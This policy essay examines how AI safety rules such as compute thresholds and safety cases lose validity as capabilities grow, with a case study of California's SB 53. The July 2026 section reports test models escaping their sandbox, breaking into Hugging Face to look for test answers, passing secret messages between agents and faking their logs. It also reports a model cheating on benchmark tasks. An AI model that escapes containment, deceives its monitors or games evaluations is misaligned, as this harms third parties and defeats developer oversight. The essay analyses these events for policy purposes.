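# Keeping AI Safety Requirements Valid as Capabilities Advance

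## What makes an AI safety requirement go out of date?

An AI safety requirement is any rule, limit or condition of approval meant to keep the risk from an AI system acceptable. For example, a company might let an AI agent propose changes to its software but forbid it to merge them without a human's approval, or a state might require developers to report serious incidents. Most requirements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, date from 2023 or later.

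All AI safety requirements rest on assumptions about what models can do, how much computing power that takes, and how well tests and safeguards work. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would make the requirement unsound. Such an assumption can fail within months without any change to the requirement's wording, and a statute or approval based on it may stay in force for years.

Some of these requirements apply to a model or its developer only if training the model took more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A law might, for instance, require anyone whose training run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety plan. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the industry, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5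 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to plan for updating the number and, if necessary, replacing training computation with another measure.

Other requirements depend on a safety case. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the definition from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". For example, a developer might argue that a coding agent is safe to use inside the company because the company's monitoring caught every act of sabotage that testers staged. Under this definition, giving the same agent wider permissions makes it a new application, which needs a new argument.

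An oversight regime is the set of bodies, duties, reviews and powers that a developer or a state uses to supervise AI systems under such rules. California created one in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the act leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

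### Three kinds of failure

A requirement can stop covering the right systems. Suppose legislators want to regulate every model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. When they write the law, only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP produce such a model, so they set the threshold there. Two years later, a better training recipe produces the same ability with 10²⁴ FLOP, and the law doesn't cover the new model, just as California's threshold didn't cover the system behind an intrusion in July 2026. A threshold can also start to cover the wrong systems. As ordinary commercial models are trained with more compute, they exceed it, and the regulator spends its time on systems that nobody meant to regulate.

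Evidence can also stop supporting a safety claim. In 2024 AISI wrote that arguments from capability tests were enough because existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control. Much more capable models, it said, might need different arguments and evidence. An argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the harm, called an inability argument, fails once the model can. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind will be working to build many of the capabilities that could undermine its case, because awareness of its own situation makes a model more useful as a product. A test also stops showing which new models are dangerous once all of them score near the top.

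The remaining failure is that the people in charge see the problem but correct it too late. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the choice of when to act an evidence dilemma, because acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and waiting leaves society exposed. California's SB 53 shows how slow the process can be. In the year after it passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. Yet their paper still lists which companies the policies should cover among the choices California has to make as implementation begins.

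These failures need different fixes. Changing a FLOP figure does not update old test results, and new test results are of little use to a regulator who needs two years to amend a rule.

### How fast the assumptions move

Researchers have the most reliable numbers for the size of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard with figures as of 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is 4× to 6× a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months or so. At 5× a year, frontier training runs take two years to reach a threshold set at 25 times the largest run at the time.

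The compute needed for any fixed capability is also falling, but estimates of how fast are much less certain. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess as a fall of about 10× a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×. At 10× a year, the compute required halves every 3.6 months. Across the interval, the halving time ranges from about two months to twelve.

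The evidence is weak. Across published estimates, the error bars run from 1.1× to 300× a year. Developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend, so researchers fit lines to a handful of points. One paper falsely assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms and data at any moment, and a critic calculated that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. The estimates also largely miss gains from the later stages of training, which account for much recent progress.

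Other estimates are both above and below that best guess. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI, estimates a much shorter halving time of two months. It tracks the model that has reached each capability level with the least compute, and its estimate depends on weights that the author chose subjectively. But that is the right model to track for a compute threshold, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold will probably be one that used unusually little compute.

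Some improvements help mainly in large training runs, which further complicates thresholds. The Epoch AI essay cites an experiment in which a newer model design was 6.3 times more efficient than its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at larger scales, small developers gain less from new methods than the headline rate suggests. But they can benefit from distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using about 3% of the compute.

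Safety cases usually depend on what a model can do and only indirectly on its compute, so they need a measure of ability. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and is explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks the agent can manage, not how long the agent works.

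METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) repeated that figure and added that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set, which lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 (about 4.3 months), according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum post on the update.

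The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is also unclear how far the trend extends beyond software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a recent speed-up on three measures, most of it in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can use that check in training. Progress on other kinds of work may be slower. But a computer can usually check whether an attack on software succeeded, so it would be prudent to use the faster figures when estimating when a limit on hacking ability will go out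 of date.

### The validity window

These rates make it possible to estimate how long an assumption will last. The validity window is the time for which a load-bearing assumption can be expected to hold:

validity window = safety margin in doublings × doubling time

The margin is how far the present capability level is from the level at which the assumption fails. If a safety case is sound for models with a time horizon below 40 hours, and the best model has one of 10 hours, the margin is log₂(40 ÷ 10), or two doublings.

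The response lag is the time from an assumption's failure until a corrected requirement is in force. It covers detecting the failure, deciding what to do about it and implementing the decision. The requirement is unsound for that whole time. To avoid a gap, its maintainers have to start this work while some margin is left and finish before the window closes. A requirement is therefore sound only if they can complete all three steps in less time than the window lasts.

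Suppose a rule takes effect on 1 January and its assumption about AI capability has a margin of two doublings, each taking four to seven months. The assumption will fail after 8 to 14 months, between September and the following March. The first annual review takes place in January, a year after the rule takes effect, and rulemaking takes another six months, so the corrected rule applies from July. Even if every official keeps to the schedule, the rule in force is unsound for four to ten months.

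METR's 131-day doubling time puts the case near the bad end of that range. Two doublings now last 262 days, so the assumption fails around 20 September and the gap is more than nine months long. To close the gap with the same margin, the regulator would have to get from first warning to new rule in 8.6 months. If rulemaking takes six months, that leaves about eleven weeks to notice the problem and settle on a response. If the eighteen-month cycle cannot change, the initial margin has to be 4.2 doublings, which means models would have to improve about eighteenfold on the chosen measure before the assumption failed.

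A compute threshold's margin is the number of times the compute needed for a dangerous capability can halve before it reaches the threshold. If a legislature sets the threshold at a quarter of the compute needed today, the margin is two halvings.

| Assumption about | Source of the rate | Doubling or halving time | Two doublings or halvings last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of frontier training runs | Epoch AI | 5.2 months (4.6 to 6) | about 10 months (9 to 12) |
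| Compute needed for a fixed capability | Epoch AI | 3.6 months (2.1 to 12) | about 7 months (4 to 24) |
| Length of tasks that models complete | *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* | 4.3 months | about 9 months |

The middle row is the troubling one because nobody can currently say whether a given threshold faces the slow or the fast end of the interval. At the slow end, the window is 24 months, which leaves six months to spare after an eighteen-month correction cycle. At the fast end, the window closes in the fifth month, long before the first annual review.

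Detection takes up more of the lag than the example allows. METR says a single time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and sometimes much longer to reach publication. METR also does not promise to cover every model. After its May 2026 update, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement. Implementation also takes time after the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent and points out that suspending the agent does nothing about code already in shipped products. It proposes auditing every release that contains the agent's work and issuing a recall if the audit fails.

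The main claim in the same worked case expires after three months. It also applies only to a stated model version, scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools) and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may not merge code until it passes the tests again. For a single frozen system, this works better than an expiry date alone, because the system does not improve along METR's trend line by itself. The window formula suits rules that apply to whatever model comes out next.

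### Where the formula misleads

AI progress comes in separate releases, but multiplying a margin by a doubling time assumes it is smooth. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of twelve. The time horizon grew by about one and a quarter doublings, while a 131-day doubling time would have predicted a little over half a doubling. A regulator with a two-doubling margin would have lost more than half of it in that one release.

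Cotra had tried to allow for faster progress. On 14 January she forecast that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, somewhat above the long-run trend, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By 5 March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. A regulator writing a rule meant to last two years is making a similar forecast, usually with less knowledge of the subject.

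The rate of AI progress can change. According to Epoch AI, frontier scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training have advanced by 6 points a year. A 12-point margin lasts two years at the slower rate and a little over ten months at the faster one, so a review date based on the progress of non-reasoning models would have been more than a year too late.

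Doublings of an AI system's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A safety margin of two doublings may therefore provide almost no protection in a range where difficulty barely rises.

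A worse difficulty is that the margin is often unknown, because both ends are hard to determine. The lower end is the present level of the best models, and METR's task set no longer measures it well. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor was at five hours, so the bottom of that interval would be almost no progress, while the top would be 3.7 doublings, enough to use up the whole margin in the example and most of a second one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert, METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 if those runs are left out, and more than 270 if cheating counts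 as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust. METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The upper end is the level at which a model becomes dangerous, and no benchmark establishes that level. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models do in practice. He compares projections of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google on real research work, at 80% success, and finds the projections 33 and 41 times too long. If he is right, some safety cases have a margin about five time-horizon doublings larger than a benchmark suggests. This fits METR's own statement that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary jobs and that agents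 do worse on messy tasks. Naam's finding is less reassuring about misuse, because someone trying to break into a computer system can let the agent fail repeatedly and needs it to succeed only once, while a research manager needs an agent that succeeds most of the time.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a developer's framework that schedules tests by a "safety buffer", to give early warning that a model is nearing a dangerous level of capability. The developer said it might test more often if the rate of progress made the buffer inadequate, but it did not say how large the buffer was or what determined how often it tested. It did commit to testing a model that showed "meaningful new capabilities". The paper argues that by the time anyone notices a jump in capability, the jump may already be larger than the safeguards can handle, and it recommends a testing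 schedule that does not depend on noticing one.

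## Why did California's compute threshold miss a major AI incident?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. The models may have been below the act's compute threshold, but a lower threshold would probably not have required a report either, because the act counts most incidents only if someone is hurt or killed, or if the losses are enormous.

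### What SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A prototype can qualify even if its developer never releases it.

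Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only large developers have to publish and follow a safety framework, and send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The act's fines, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. A start-up with a model above the threshold therefore has to report an incident but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't.

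A developer has 15 days to report after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Condition for reporting | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No reported harm on this scale |
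| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Arguable |

Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm on the scale in the table's second row. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

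Legislators narrowed the bill late in its passage. A September 2025 committee analysis from the California Assembly lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including dropping models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The legislature acknowledged this gap in the act's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

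The act's whistleblower chapter sets no compute threshold for models. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers any foundation model and includes the theft of model weights, even if the theft only damages property. An employee who manages these risks at a frontier developer can therefore warn the Attorney General about a dangerous model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. But the California Legislature only "encouraged" developers to report an injury caused by such a model.

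### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined the models to an isolated test environment. The models escaped onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the test answers, and broke into its production systems to look for them. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

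The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

Later findings made the episode look worse. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the news site Mission Local, describes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The models were running as many agents, which left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, but it limited the investigators to activity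 from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked.

### Which condition excluded it?

Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on 10 August, at least 20 days after OpenAI learned of the intrusion, so any report that SB 53 required was already due. In CalMatters' automatic transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a legislator asks Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, whether the state's reporting portal has received anything. Snow replies that the office is working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

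Snow did not say which threshold. The answer referred back to an earlier remark by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, that no company had met the act's thresholds when it passed. If Bauer-Kahan meant the compute threshold, Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4 used about five times that amount contradicts the remark, because xAI released the model in July 2025, two months before the governor signed the act. Bauer-Kahan then listed the conditions as a compute threshold, a spending threshold, injury or death to 50 people, or a billion dollars in damage. That list is slightly wrong, because the act's test is based on a company's revenue, not its spending, and a single bodily injury is enough to make a loss of control reportable.

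The text of the act gives a clearer answer than the testimony. Even if California had no compute threshold and the act covered every model, OpenAI would not have had to report the intrusion. It did not qualify as a loss of control because nobody was hurt, and the harm was far too small to qualify as a catastrophe. The 10²⁶ threshold may have been a second obstacle, but it is unclear whether the two models were above it. If either was, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion under a version of the act without the injury requirement.

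Without any injury, the intrusion might have qualified only under the deception category, since agents that fake their activity logs are plausibly deceiving their developer to get around its monitoring. The act excludes deception only when it occurs in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED therefore overstates the exclusion when it reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

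The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The intrusion was the right type of event, since models that had evaded their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. OpenAI could argue that stealing test answers from a software platform falls far short of a billion dollars in damage, though the state could reply that the wording concerns risk, and that the same behaviour aimed at a hospital or a water system could do damage on that scale. METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, after Snow had testified, so the office may not have known about the faked logs when it reached its view. If the deception argument is right, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on the compute threshold, because the duty to report deception also applies only to models above 10²⁶.

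The office later pointed to the type of incident, with a spokesperson telling Mission Local that the act was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and on 18 November the state published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It recommends expanding incident reporting, setting baseline standards for all AI companies, requiring independent testing, and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Wider incident reporting would address the injury requirement. The baseline standards would also apply to developers below the compute threshold, if "all" is meant literally.

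These are still only recommendations. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), which republishes a release from the governor's office, reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. January will be six months after the intrusion, and the response lag will continue until a new law is in force. SB 53's yearly review, due to begin by 1 January 2027, covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developers but not the definition of an incident, so it will not close the gap.

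The gap is also spreading to other states. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

A mandatory report may not have told the state much. SB 53 requires the reporting form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will see only anonymized yearly totals and summaries. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything the act would produce.

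But companies choose what to disclose. Anthropic searched its test logs only after OpenAI had gone public, and found three cases where its models had entered real organizations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. A short mandatory report in May might have given the state a reason to ask questions two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

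State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July intrusion. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to the largest models.

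### How a fixed line loses its meaning

Even if the compute line did not decide the July case, it will matter more with time, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If a capability takes C₀ FLOP when legislators choose the line, the compute needed to match it after time *t* is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the halving time. One 2024 estimate put the halving time at eight months. Sixteen months is two halvings, so a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP can then do what once took 10²⁶. Five years is seven and a half halvings, which brings the figure down to about 5.5 × 10²³.

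The choice of halving time makes a large difference, as a comparison with Epoch AI's best guess of 3.6 months and the slow end of its interval shows:

| Halving time | Equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP after 16 months | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| 3.6 months | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | about 10²¹ |

The bottom right figure is doubtful. A single data-center chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs 10²¹ operations in about a month. With a halving time of two months, the fast end of Epoch AI's interval, the same chip could reproduce a 10²⁶-operation model in under a quarter of an hour after five years, which is not credible. Any given ability presumably requires some minimum amount of computation, whatever the method, and the formula doesn't account for this. The formula is a reasonable guide for a year or two, but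 a bad one for five years at fast rates.

SB 53's compute threshold was already almost two years old when Newsom signed the law in September 2025. President Biden's executive order on AI had used the same figure, 10²⁶ operations, in October 2023. If that figure was right then, and the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the equivalent threshold in December 2026 is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a twenty-fifth of the one in force.

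Some evidence suggests that models below the threshold already matter. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, most of that year's releases from a leading developer were not frontier models under California law. SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish transparency reports for them or to report an incident that one of them caused, even if it killed someone.

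The statement covers only "most" models, so the largest and most dangerous ones could still be above the line. It also covers only "released" models, which excludes any that Anthropic keeps for its own use, though SB 53 applies to those too. If McCandlish counted only the main training run, the figure is too low for SB 53, which adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a small model learned from a larger one's outputs, the total depends on whether the larger model's training counts too, and the act does not mention that case. A statement about Anthropic's models is also no evidence about the size of the OpenAI models in the July intrusion.

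Kyla Guru, Anthropic's witness at the August hearing, said that a "non frontier model" had taken part in one of Anthropic's incidents, and asked whether legislators should lower the threshold now that less capable models were doing dangerous things. Guru may not have been using the term in its legal sense, so the model could still have been above the 10²⁶ threshold. But the testimony does show that a model need not be among a company's best to break into a real organization's systems.

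Guru also described attackers who split an operation into simple steps, pass some of them to less capable models that anyone can download, and return to a frontier model to finish. A compute threshold applies to each model separately, so it can cover one part of such an attack and miss the rest. A related problem is that the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software unless the frontier model materially contributed.

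### The line also covers more ordinary models

Growing training budgets have the opposite effect. The legislature wanted SB 53 to follow "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a fixed compute threshold covers every later model that exceeds it, even after the frontier has moved far beyond it.

In July 2025, Grok 4 had five times the training compute of a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest training runs grow from Grok 4's level at Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year, they will reach about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP in July 2027. A developer will then need only 1/125 of the largest run's compute to train a model that legally counts as a frontier model.

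A small company takes on a modest extra burden. It has to report incidents and publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The costly duties begin at $500 million in revenue. But that number is fixed too, and as the AI business grows, more companies will pass it with products that aren't at the frontier. The Office of Emergency Services, which has to review every incident report developers submit, would spend more of its time on these products.

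For now, models below the threshold are the more urgent problem. The growth figures describe the largest training runs, and McCandlish's statement suggests that much of what companies sell is smaller. An unnecessary transparency report takes a company a few days of work, but without an incident report, the state may not know that a model has broken into someone's network.

A compute threshold can cover unremarkable models and miss more dangerous ones at the same time. In 2027, one developer might train an unremarkable model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and have to report any injury it causes, while a competitor uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that is far better at hacking and has no such duty. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, as some people propose, would cover the competitor's model, but also many more unremarkable ones.

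## How could a compute threshold be kept meaningful?

Lawmakers can keep a compute threshold meaningful by letting officials change the number or by adding a measure other than training compute. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows both. But negotiators chose its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and it apparently had not changed by September 2026.

### The EU's presumption

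The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose AI for models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

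The European Commission uses training compute as a shortcut, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the developer can contest this presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it does not present a systemic risk. California's law has no such procedure.

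When the Commission designates a model itself, it should consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the act. These include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size and quality of the training data, training compute, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and its reach. The Commission presumes a large reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. It can therefore regulate a dangerous model below 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if it knows about the model.

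According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or reasonably foreseeing that it will, and explain how it estimated the compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the same guidelines, notes that notification can be due before training ends. A developer that contests the classification can submit benchmark results or scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and compute. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence. It can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation.

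### A power the Commission has not used

The European Union (2024) also requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware (Article 51(3)). The Commission does this by delegated act, a kind of regulation it can adopt without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. A new threshold could therefore take effect within about six months of the Commission's decision.

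Better algorithms and more efficient hardware can justify moving the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers train above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the most advanced models. The act's definition supports raising the threshold because it compares each model with the current frontier. A regulator concerned with what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with other models, would lower the threshold.

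In early 2026 the Commission seemed ready to review the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed the review among the year's priorities and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July, postponing the duties for high-risk systems among other changes, but an online copy of the act from September still gives the threshold as 10²⁵. The delay so far has come from deciding whether to change the threshold, since the procedure for changing it is fairly quick.

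It is unclear how many models now exceed the threshold. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) attributes a count of 12 to Epoch AI in April. A month later, the same site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number above 30, again citing Epoch AI. The higher figure is more plausible, because Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 such models in June 2025, but even that is probably too low by now. The May post also cites Epoch AI for a 44-fold annual growth in compute, while Epoch AI's own dashboard shows fivefold growth. Bertuzzi wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months.

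### Other ways to draw the line

Suppose a start-up has $80 million in revenue and spends $300 million a year on AI research. It trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that matches the best models of the year before. The largest training runs at the time take 10²⁷ FLOP. Whether a law covers this model depends on the design of its threshold:

| Design | Rule in this example | Does it cover the model? |
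|---|---|---|
| California's fixed line | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | No |
| Lower fixed line | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Falling index | 10²⁶ FLOP two years ago, cut tenfold a year to 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Rising index | 10²⁵ FLOP two years ago, raised fivefold a year to 2.5 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Relative line | At least a tenth of the largest training run, so 10²⁶ FLOP | No |
| Developer test | Revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | No |
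| Capability score | At least last year's best score | Yes, if testers let the model use enough computation |
| Compute filter, then tests | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, then the same capability test | Yes, on the same condition |

The simplest change is to lower the fixed threshold. A developer can estimate its training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, so it knows before training starts whether the law will apply. A lower threshold would still go out of date, just as California's does. A tenfold reduction would be cancelled out once the compute needed for a given capability had halved about 3.3 times, which would take 27 months if the halving time is eight months, but only 12 months at Epoch AI's best guess of 3.6 months. A developer can also avoid the threshold by stopping a run just short of it or by leaving some stages of training out of the count.

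An index would adjust the threshold automatically, much as some tax thresholds rise with inflation. The threshold could fall with the compute needed for a fixed capability, or rise with the size of the largest training runs. If the statute fixes the rate, developers can calculate the threshold years ahead, but the rate is hard to choose. Given Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²² after two years to track a fixed capability. On chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, a run at the bottom of that range costs about $56,000, so the law would cover ordinary university laboratories. The legislature could instead tie the index to a published estimate and correct the rate as evidence improves, but then developers could not plan as far ahead. They would also have a reason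 to withhold the compute figures that researchers need for the estimate.

With a relative threshold, the regulator compares developers with each other. The law might cover every model that took at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, or it might cover the five leading developers. Either rule requires data on everyone's training runs, including secret ones. A developer could be subject to the law in March and exempt in June because a rival finished a bigger model, though an annual list would make that less disruptive. A company that hides its largest run could also keep the threshold low for its competitors, and under a top-five rule, the sixth-ranked developer would have a reason not to move up.

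A relative line is based on the assumption that only models near the frontier are dangerous. This may be partly true for hacking, because last year's models are less of a threat to defenders who have used this year's models to find and fix flaws in their software. It is much less true for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities has the same weakness. The start-up in the example would be above 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could argue that its model only matches last year's frontier and is no longer among the most advanced. If the Commission agreed, the model would escape duties that applied to an equally capable one a year earlier.

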